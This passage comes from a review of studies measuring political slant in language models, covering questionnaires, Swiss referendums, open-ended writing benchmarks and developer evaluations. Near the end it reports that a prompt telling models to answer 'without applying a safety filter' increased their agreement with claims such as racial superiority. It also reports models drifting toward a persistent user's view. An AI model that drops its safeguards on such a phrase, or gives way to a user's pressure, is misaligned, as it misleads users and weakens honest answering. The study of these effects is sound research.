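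Faulborn and colleagues blame the exaggeration on the compass's loaded wording. In their example, GPT-3.5 agreed with a compass item saying that people who refuse work "should not expect society's support", but also with a survey item saying that government should do more to provide for everyone. The example shows that framing matters, but it can't explain the exaggeration, because the compass item drew the more right-wing answer. A person could also consistently hold both views. The two tests also cover different issues, which may account for the gap. Wording the same issues in both styles would separate the effect of wording from the effect of issue choice.

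The survey's long record doesn't validate the political labels either, because two of the researchers assigned them themselves. One item praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. Its reversed version calls for a democratic leader accountable to the people. Agreeing with the reversed version counts as left-wing, although most conservatives in a democracy would agree with it.

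The results behind these averages varied a lot between prompts. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when asked to give its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". For eight of the eleven models, forcing a choice from 1 to 5 gave a result far from the average of the other prompts.

### What happens to refusals

A model near the center may have balanced views or may simply avoid giving any. In the formula that Faulborn and colleagues use, neutral answers add to the denominator but not to the numerator, so a model that often declines to take a side moves toward zero. Here are three imaginary models answering 20 questions, with left-wing answers scored −1 and right-wing answers +1:

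| Model | Left | Right | Declined | Score with refusals as 0 | Score from answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 12 | −0.30 | −0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | None |

Model B leans much further left than A whenever it answers, but they get the same score. In general,

score with refusals as 0 = share of questions answered × score from answers only.

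For B this is 0.4 × −0.75 = −0.30. Model C looks like a perfect centrist although it has expressed no position at all.

An item response model can keep the two behaviors apart by working in two stages. In its simplest form, it uses the equation for legislators' votes twice:

P(answers) = Φ(δw − γ)

P(agrees, if it answers) = Φ(βx − α)

Here w is the model's willingness to answer, x is its leaning, and the other symbols describe the question. Many models may decline to answer a question about abortion (a high γ), but this doesn't show which way they lean. In 2025, researchers applied a two-stage method of this kind to a 105-item inventory, with "prefer not to answer" as an explicit option. They trained liberal and conservative versions of two model families as reference points for the scale. Unmodified models often declined to answer, and the researchers argue that this calls earlier claims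 of partisan bias into question. The reference points call for some caution because fine-tuning can change more than a model's leaning.

Separating the stages also doesn't help if a model declines selectively. If B refused exactly the questions it would have given right-wing answers to, its −0.75 would be misleading too. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) found that refusals can depend on who is asking. In conversations about abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of users who had presented themselves as strongly conservative and with almost nobody else. Timoneda counts as a refusal any reply that describes both sides without choosing one, so a narrower definition would raise these figures.

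### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

Even a perfectly scored questionnaire might not predict what a model does elsewhere. The model-role experiments in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, for example, did not establish a simple link between compass coordinates and harm in practical tasks. Swiss referendums allow a direct test of whether questionnaire answers predict political choices, since citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler gave models both a voting-advice questionnaire and proposals from real referendums.

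The questionnaire was Smartvote, from the 2023 election. It asks, for example, whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler used 67 of its 75 questions, leaving out those about dividing up a budget. The possible answers are yes (100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) and no (0), and 184 elected members of the National Council had also answered. Agreement between a model and a party is

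100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²).

Comparing "yes" with "rather yes" gives a score of 93.75, and comparing "yes" with "no" gives 0. Unusable answers counted as 50, the neutral midpoint. Four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions were excluded, which limits the distortion from these neutral scores.

All 66 remaining models fell within a small area left of parliament's center, and their country of origin made no detectable difference. They leaned significantly left in nine of 13 policy areas, but not on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. The flagship models of 19 families agreed with one another more than members of the same party typically do (92.3 against 88.6).

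For the second test, nine leading models received the official booklets for 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and had to answer yes or no. The main results use the short German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no usable answer to 98% of these, which left eight models. The test compared the models' answers with the parties' official voting recommendations. The Green Liberals (GLP) list theirs in their *Parolenspiegel* (2026). In March 2026, for example, they supported a law on individual taxation, which passed, and opposed the "200 francs are enough" initiative on the public broadcaster, which failed.

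The parties the models agreed with most were different on the questionnaire and the referendums. The eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but with the Centre 22 points more on the referendums. For each model, Barmettler calculates the rank correlation between the six parties' left-to-right positions and the model's agreement with them. The average went from −0.77 on the questionnaire to +0.34 on the referendums.

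The positive figure does not mean that the models became right-wing. A rank correlation looks for a steady rise or fall, and it describes a peak in the middle poorly. Here is an invented model:

| | Social Democrats | Greens | Green Liberals | Centre | Liberals | People's Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50% | 48% | 62% | 75% | 66% | 45% |

The correlation is 0.03, but raising agreement with the right-wing People's Party to 55% increases it to 0.54, even though the Centre is still the model's closest match by far. None of the eight positive or flat correlations was significant by itself. The change between the two tests was significant (p = 0.008) because it went the same way for all eight models, which would happen by chance once in 128 times. But all eight voted on the same 48 proposals, so this p-value doesn't show that another set of referendums would produce the same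 change.

### Two models that nearly always vote no

The table combines Barmettler's results for the short summaries. The last two columns refer to the German version, and a close vote is one in which the winning side got at most 55%.

| Model | Yes votes: German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same answer in all languages | Matched the result | Matched in close votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
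| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 69.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 53.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% | 72.9% | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% | 69.6% | 38.5% |
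| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% | 60.4% | 53.8% |

In German, Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%. Barmettler attributes this to an aversion to change, because both models rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates (91% and 94% for Grok, 78% and 88% for Mistral). But the models cast so few yes votes that the comparison can't rule out a leaning. Mistral supported five of 23 progressive proposals and two of 17 conservative ones, which is almost twice the rate of support for progressive proposals.

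The models may also favor the word "no" itself. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to classify legal texts, first with two neutral options and then with yes-or-no questions. In English, all five chose "no" more often than they had chosen the equivalent neutral option. Four of them also said "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, so a preference for disagreeing can't explain the pattern. In German, Braun found no consistent pattern across models, though a smaller Mistral model said "no" more than three times as often as it had chosen the neutral equivalent.

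Mistral Large's Romansh answers fit this kind of habit better than caution about change. In Romansh, 82% of the model's usable answers were yes, but it gave no usable answer to 42% of the proposals, and counting those as no would reduce the yes share to about 48%. A general aversion to change shouldn't disappear when the booklet is in another language. Asking whether the current law should stay as it is would help separate the two explanations, because a model biased against change would say yes and one biased toward the word "no" would still say no.

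Neither explanation fully accounts for the votes. The published percentages imply that 22 of the 48 proposals passed, and that Mistral's eight yes votes and Grok's three were all for proposals that passed. If Mistral had picked its eight at random, the chance that all of them passed would have been less than one in a thousand. Some information about the proposals or their results must have influenced the few yes votes.

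### One proposal in four languages

GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral did so on 50%. These percentages depend on how often a model answers yes. Grok and Qwen both reached 83.3%, but if answers in different languages were unrelated, a model with Grok's yes rates would still give four matching answers about 61% of the time. For Qwen, that figure is about 13%, so chance explains much less of its consistency. After correction for the number of comparisons, only Llama and Mistral showed significant differences between languages.

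Barmettler found no sign that the models imitated the political divide between Switzerland's German-speaking and French-speaking regions. The gap between a proposal's results in German-speaking and French-speaking cantons was not significantly correlated with the gap between the models' answers in the two languages (−0.23), though a sample of 48 votes would reveal a modest correlation only about half the time. The prompts also kept the proposal's title in German throughout, so the study may underestimate the effect of language.

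Refusal rates varied just as much. Gemini's rate on German questions fell from 98% to 13% when the prompt included the full booklet, while Grok's rose from under 9% to between 22% and 27% with the two longer texts. Barmettler describes this as inconsistent safety filtering. But the study also counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph answers as refusals, so some of the recorded refusals may be failures to answer in one word.

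### Why the two tests disagree

Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete costs. The materials don't fit this well. The questionnaire's minimum wage of 4,000 francs is already a concrete policy, and its prompts included arguments for and against, while the short referendum summaries left such arguments out. Adding them changed few votes, and Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues found that models agreed most with left-wing parties on real parliamentary motions, which are also concrete proposals. But motions often ask for action without specifying the costs, so they don't fully test the explanation.

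All eight models shifted away from the left, but aversion to change could help explain this only for Grok and Mistral. Such an aversion could bring models closer to the center because left-wing parties support more reforms. The other six models voted yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals, compared with the 46% that Swiss voters accepted, so they showed no special reluctance to approve changes.

The switch from four answers to two may have contributed. Barmettler rules this out on the grounds that merging the answers can't reverse the direction of the pattern, but a small example shows that it can:

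| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Agreement, four answers | Agreement, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 75 | 75 | 0 | | |
| Left party | 25 | 25 | 0 | 83% | 33% |
| Right party | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63% | 67% |

The model and the left party are on opposite sides of the first two questions, but only mildly. Merging the answers into yes or no turns these small differences into complete disagreements, and the right party becomes the closer match. One could easily check whether this happened often enough to matter by merging the existing Smartvote answers in the same way and repeating the analysis.

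The models may remember how the votes turned out, which is a more serious problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude each matched the outcome in 12 of the 13 close votes. A model that judges proposals on their merits has little reason to match the outcome so often when the public is almost evenly split, and random guessing would do so less than 0.2% of the time. These two models were also the most consistent across languages, as one would expect if they were recalling results.

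A model that repeated every result from memory would agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side, and in Switzerland the parties of the center win most often. Memory could therefore explain the shift toward the center. Barmettler argues that even perfect memory couldn't, because knowing the result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with, but for a model that repeats the results, it does. General knowledge could have a similar effect, since a model that had learned that initiatives usually fail could match many results without having memorized any particular vote. According to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, voters accepted only 26 of 234 popular initiatives between 1848 and 2024, but 123 of 210 optional referendums.

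The study compares votes from before and after the models' release. Command A matched 80% of earlier results and 75% (six of eight) of later ones, while Llama matched 75% and 62.5% (five of eight). Eight later votes per model are too few to detect anything but a very large drop. Memory of the results can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and Command A did no better than chance on close votes and still moved away from the left. Referendums held after all these models were released would give a cleaner test. On June 14, 2026, for example, voters accepted a change to the civilian service law that the Green Liberals had opposed.

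Eight models are too few to establish that a model's questionnaire position "does not predict" its referendum votes. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55), but with a sample that small it would have to exceed about 0.74 in either direction to be significant. The data are compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. The models' questionnaire positions were also very similar, which left little variation to predict votes from. A better test would include models with deliberately different leanings, such as copies fine-tuned toward the left and the right.

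The referendum test is itself close to a questionnaire, since it asks for a one-word answer that has no consequences. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) makes the same criticism of many studies that compare models' test scores with their behavior. The Swiss results are good evidence that a left-leaning questionnaire score doesn't always carry over to another set of yes-or-no questions, but they are little evidence of what models write when people ask about politics in their own words.

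## Political slant in open-ended answers

People who ask a chatbot about politics usually want an explanation, an essay or help with an argument, and don't limit it to "yes" or "no". A model that opposes the death penalty whenever it has to choose might still describe both sides fairly when it can answer at length. Another might refuse to choose but write essays with facts that favor one side. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer the quizzes in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, so we can learn little from the quizzes about what their users read. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* found that models often take different stances in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones.

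Open-ended answers have no built-in score, so researchers have to decide whether to measure the words a model uses, the side it takes, how equally it helps both sides, or the slant readers notice.

### The vocabulary of Congress

Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, measures the slant of model-written text using two-word phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Democrats tend to talk about "gun violence" and the "minimum wage", and Republicans about "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases". Rozado selected the 1,000 phrases most typical of each party from remarks in Congress between 2010 and 2022, leaving out phrases that the *New York Times* seldom uses.

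Each model then wrote 810 policy recommendations on 27 topics and 4,350 short texts about 290 public figures. To compare a model's use of the phrases with each party's, Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

Here M is the average of the distributions P and Q, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'.

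Suppose there are only two phrases, "minimum wage" and "tax increases". Democrats use them in the proportion 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80, and a model 60 to 40. The model's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans, so its score is 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09.

All 20 chatbots were closer to the Democrats, and six base models leaned the same way more mildly. When Rozado applied the method to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the scores correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. The method can therefore rank texts by slant, but this doesn't show that a score of zero is neutral. RightwingGPT, a model fine-tuned on right-leaning material, scored only slightly Republican. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". In that case, ordinary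 nonpartisan prose would look Democratic too. The choice of topics can also affect the scores. "Voting rights" is both a topic in the prompts and a typical Democratic phrase, so repeating the question can move a model's score left. Other topics, such as Second Amendment rights, may move scores toward the Republicans in the same way.

Rozado also had GPT-4o-mini label the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rate the tone of the texts about public figures. The chatbots also took three political questionnaires ten times each. They leaned left on every measure. For example, they wrote more positively about left-of-center figures, although differences in what the figures had done could partly explain this.

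Rozado standardized the four results and averaged them into a ranking. The least slanted chatbots were Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B and xAI's Grok Beta, and the most slanted were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The four measures are not fully independent, because three use the same texts and GPT-4o-mini did the grading for two of the measures. Rozado cautions that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking, and the results may not apply outside the United States.

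### Writing requests from real users

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) based *IssueBench* on what people actually ask chatbots to write. They collected 1.77 million opening prompts from five sets of conversations and used filters and GPT-4 to find about 32,100 political ones. They extracted 212 issues, such as "the legalization of marijuana", from clusters of similar prompts.

About 8,700 of the political prompts asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a blank and removed any wording that favored a side, but kept the users' spelling, as in "write me a poeem about". This produced 3,916 different templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral version, a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining every version with every template makes 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

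The researchers tested ten models on 1,000 of the templates. Llama 3.1 70B graded each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". In checks against human labels, it sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook one side for the other.

When given the neutral versions, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 issues and for or against on 111. Some of the one-sidedness is welcome, since 25 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. The model was reliably neutral about the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favor of gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, which divide Americans. The wording of the issues may contribute to this slant, because an essay about "the use of gender-inclusive language" is likely to include reasons for using it. Adding "the use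 of traditional gendered language" as a separate issue would test this.

Users could usually get a text that took the side they asked for. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly favorable texts on 167 issues when the prompt was positive and mostly critical ones on 197 when it was negative. The difference between these counts is probably due in large part to the model's tendency not to praise crimes and hateful ideologies. Across the ten models, the more often a model praised something by default, the less often it wrote a wholly critical text on request (a correlation of −0.58).

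The models were very similar, and the average divergence between any two was below 0.03 on the measure Rozado used. But a small divergence can reflect a noticeable difference, since splits of 60–40 and 80–20 in the two-phrase example differ by only 0.035. The largest differences concerned China's political system and internet restrictions, on which the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were more favorable or more neutral. A later study in English and Chinese, *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), found that a model's origin was the better predictor of differences on US governance and foreign policy.

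To look for partisan slant, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote on political issues. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of 20 issues. On a scale from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favor), their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. A gap this wide is good evidence of a leaning on these issues, but the researchers note that the issues and the website's visitors may not be representative.

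The comparison is less reliable for judging how extreme the models are. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5. A model would get −0.5 if half its texts opposed the death penalty and the other half were neutral. The voters could answer only yes or no, so their score can be near zero even if most of them feel strongly.

### Role-play under pressure

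Writing requests usually end after one answer, but *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts eight models through 20 role-play scenarios with four stages each. In one scenario, the police install AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue, crime falls, and the system wrongly flags the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model describes its thoughts and decides what to do.

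Three judge models rated every response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five coded as left-wing and five as right-wing. The overall score is the weighted sum of these ratings after subtracting 10 from each. It ranges from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

Seven models scored on the left and Grok on the right, although the paper gives Grok's average as −7.8, −17.8 and −22.7 in different places. The −7.8 figure is not significantly different from zero. Between the first and last stages, the models moved only 0.6 points to the left on average. Grok moved furthest, 8.4 points to the right. The models took firmer positions than when they answered direct political questions, averaging 4.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1. But the wording of the prompts, which asked what was "non-negotiable", called for firm answers, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a model's tendencies from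 those of the character it plays.

A balanced text that the researchers wrote as a control scored +15.5. They attribute this to the judges, but the formula is probably part of the cause, because it counts "nuanced pragmatism" as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing. Suppose a text gets 18 for pragmatism, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. With weights of 0.875 and −1, its score is

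8 × 0.875 + (−6) × (−1) = 13,

without any left-wing content. Measured from the balanced text, and using the averages in the paper's table of traits, Gemini is close to neutral (14.2) and six other models are about 5 to 12 points to its left. The same two traits account for 7.7 of Grok's 17.8 points to the right in that table.

The models' positions on particular issues were also more mixed than the scores suggest. All eight leaned against teaching gender theory in elementary schools, and Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage.

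Khetan and Khetan chose judges from the left, middle and right of their early results so that the judges' slants would cancel out. This may not work, since Sakhawat, Islam and Farhin (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model's position on questionnaires did not significantly predict its mistakes in classifying political bias.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests in late 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" at the time, so both companies had reason to want good results.

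OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. For each topic, one question is neutral, one leans slightly left, one leans slightly right, and two are emotionally charged, one liberal and one conservative. The charged conservative question about the border begins "Our country is being invaded", and the liberal one contains the phrase "racist border militarization". The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering personal political opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

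Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was strongest on charged liberal questions, but this doesn't establish a left-wing leaning, because a model that agreed with every angry user would also score badly. The liberal and conservative versions also aren't direct counterparts. The mild liberal question about the border asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the conservative one asks what an open border would cost.

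OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics, such as requests for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model had refused. On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

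The Claude models ran with Anthropic's usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to not having one.

Each company also had one of its own models grade the results. A grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, or miss biases it shares with the model it grades. OpenAI also wrote the reference answers it used to check its grader. Anthropic tried other graders and found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgments. But two graders that each rate 90% of pairs as even-handed would agree on 82% by chance. The two graders' scores for the tested models had a correlation of 0.86, which is encouraging but based on six models, one of which scored far below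 the rest.

The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, while Claude marked it down. Anthropic mentions that human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation. The models agreed more often, but that doesn't make them more accurate, since they could be making the same mistakes. Having Democrats and Republicans rate the same pairs would be a better check of their accuracy.

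### Letting readers judge

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models 30 political questions and had Americans, rather than other models, grade the anonymized answers in head-to-head comparisons. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, on 18 of the questions, readers from both parties perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The Democrats' judgments are the most persuasive part of the study, because partisans who mistook their own views for neutral would not have noticed a slant toward their own side.

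One answer, from an Alibaba model, called for abolishing the death penalty because it allows no second chances, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers perceived the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted and of higher quality. Hall warns that readers may perceive a slant in a factually correct statement, and that neutral wording can favor the status quo.

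### Thirty words or a full answer

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* gave a similar set of questions to six newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the other 93%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

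The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present both sides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions one after another. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
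| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions where at least 30% of Democrats supported the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans supported the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether the US should conquer territory for resources.

An answer can present both sides and still favor one. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 regraded the answers behind the last row, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. The *Post*'s headline figure therefore exaggerates how often GPT-5.5 ignores the right, but the model does seem to lean left. The graders were again made by the companies whose models they graded, though the author checked samples by hand.

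Models can rank differently in longer conversations. Vetto, a company that tests AI models, had a simulated user argue with each model for 26 to 30 messages while a panel of four models judged its neutrality. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, at 30%. The most common failure was drifting toward the user's view, so a model that presents both sides in a short answer may still give way to a persistent user.

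### Three standards of neutrality

These tests judge slant by different standards, such as whether a text resembles one party's language, whether a model treats mirrored requests unequally, or whether readers perceive a slant. The results for three companies show how much the choice of standard may matter. Rozado's ranking combines party language with three other measures.

| Company | Rozado's ranking (1 = least slanted of 20) | Anthropic's even-handedness score | Slant perceived by readers |
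|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 19th, Gemini 1.5 Flash 20th | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% | Least of the eight companies |
| xAI | Grok Beta 2nd | Grok 4 96% | Second most |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 17th | GPT-5 89% | Most |

The studies tested different versions of the models, which could explain some of the disagreement. The standards can also conflict over a single answer. A careful account of the death penalty that mentions the number of African Americans on death row uses a typically Democratic phrase, although readers from both parties might consider it fair. A model could also write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favor the left whenever a user asks a neutral question. Readers would probably notice this slant, but Anthropic's even-handedness score would not detect it.

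Equal treatment is a questionable goal when the evidence favors one side. If one user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines are safe and another asks for one arguing that they are dangerous, equally convincing essays would mislead the second user. A model that corrects the second user treats the requests differently, and some readers will see that as political.

The researchers also disagree about whether a model should include opposing arguments unprompted. Anthropic measures how often models do this and treats it as a sign of balance. Röttger and colleagues treat it as a mild distortion when a user has asked for a one-sided text, because the user didn't ask for those views. A developer that trained a model to add more counterarguments could improve its result on one test and worsen it on the other.

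## How stable the measured leanings are

A measured leaning is of little use if it depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the exact wording of the request. Two studies from 2024 drew attention to this problem. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* found that minimal rewording was enough to change models' answers, according to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, by Ceron, Falk and colleagues, set a higher standard. As Sakhawat and colleagues describe it, a model has a political worldview only if its answers stay the same under rewording and are also consistent across policy areas.

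Later studies seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure stability at different levels. A single answer is stable if the model keeps rejecting "The rich are too highly taxed" however the researcher asks. A coordinate is stable if the total score stays the same, even if individual answers shift left and right and cancel out. An ordering is stable if one model remains to the left of another. If all models move two points to the right, every coordinate changes but the ordering doesn't, whereas if two models are only 0.05 points apart, a shift of 0.1 in one of them can reverse their order.

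### How the Political Compass weighs answers

The Political Compass doesn't publish its scoring formula. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 complete sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear formula to the coordinates it returned. The typical error was 0.003 points on 50 sets not used in the fitting.

Of the 62 propositions, 18 affect only the economic coordinate and 43 affect only the social one. The remaining proposition, about restricting "predator multinationals", affects neither. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, or the social coordinate by 0.47. Since 18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 are both about 20, each axis can run from −10 to 10.

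These weights determine where a model lands if it ignores the content of the propositions:

| Way of answering | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| At random, average of many tests | 0 | 0 |
| At random, range of 95% of single tests | −3.9 to 3.9 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| Always the first option, averaged over both option orders | 0 | 0 |
| Always "strongly disagree" | 0 | about −4.5 |

The ranges in the second row come from the variances that Debevc and colleagues calculate for random answers, which are 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis (standard deviations of 1.98 and 1.24). A model that answers at random therefore has about a one in 15 chance of scoring −3 or further left on economics in a single test. Over many tests, the same model's average score approaches the center, which makes it look politically moderate.

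Always choosing "strongly disagree" has no effect on the economic coordinate, because agreement counts as right-wing on nine economic propositions and left-wing on the other nine. Among the social propositions, agreement counts as authoritarian on 31, such as "An eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth", and libertarian on only 12. Rejecting everything therefore gives a social score of about −(31 − 12) × 0.47/2 = −4.5, well into the libertarian half of the scale. Debevc and colleagues report a similar distance, 4.36 points, but toward the authoritarian end. They seem to have the sign reversed, since a model would get an authoritarian score by strongly agreeing with everything. Most models score as libertarian, and a habit of rejecting propositions would contribute to that result but would not explain their left-wing economic scores.

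Guessing on some propositions pulls a model's score toward 0, just as scoring refusals as 0 does. A model that gives the most left-wing answer to 30% of the economic propositions and guesses on the rest has an expected score of −3. A more capable model with the same politics that guesses less will score further left. For this reason, Debevc and colleagues caution against treating larger models' scores, which are further from 0, as evidence of stronger commitment.

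A model can score near the center without giving moderate answers. With no persona, Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of the economic propositions. But only half of its economic answers pointed left, as expected from guessing, so the left and right answers canceled out. For Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the family, 71% of the economic answers pointed left. Asking that model to be a centrist mostly made its answers milder. The share of strong answers on economics fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only to 64%.

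### Three hundred ways to ask

Debevc and colleagues tested four Gemma 3 and four Qwen 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in 14 languages. They varied the introduction, the wording of the instruction, the option labels (such as A to D or 1 to 4), the option order, and whether the question or the options came first. They also ran each model at three levels of numerical precision. Including personas, there are 134,400 possible combinations, so they used Latin hypercube sampling to draw 300 for each model, persona and level of precision. This method spreads the draws so that every setting appears about equally often (each language about 21 times in 300).

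Instead of collecting written answers, the researchers read the probability the model gave to each of the four options. They could then split the variation in a coordinate C into two parts:

Var(C) = average of Var(C | s) + Var(average of C | s),

where s is one way of asking. The first part is the model's uncertainty when the prompt stays the same, and the second is the effect of changing the prompt. Suppose a model averages −4 with one prompt and −2 with another, and its answers to each prompt have a variance of 3. The two averages are each one point from their midpoint, so the second part is 1 and the total is 4. The researchers split the second part further, into the effects of language, wording and the other settings, plus a remainder that these settings don't explain individually.

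Language, the introduction, the wording of the instruction and the order of the options all had statistically significant effects on both coordinates for the seven models above 1 billion parameters. Language had one of the strongest effects, often moving a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Precision had the weakest. With so many observations, even trivial effects are statistically significant, so the size of an effect in points is more informative. A half-point shift would leave a model at −5 in the left half of the compass, but it could easily change the model's rank among similar models.

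An introduction that told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a much larger effect. In a version of the test with written answers, it moved the social coordinate toward the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. On the four-step answer scale, agreement with the proposition about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps, and agreement that astrology explains many things accurately rose by 1.20. The models had become more willing to accept any statement they were given, and the compass scored this as a political change.

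### Why another study finds almost no effect of wording

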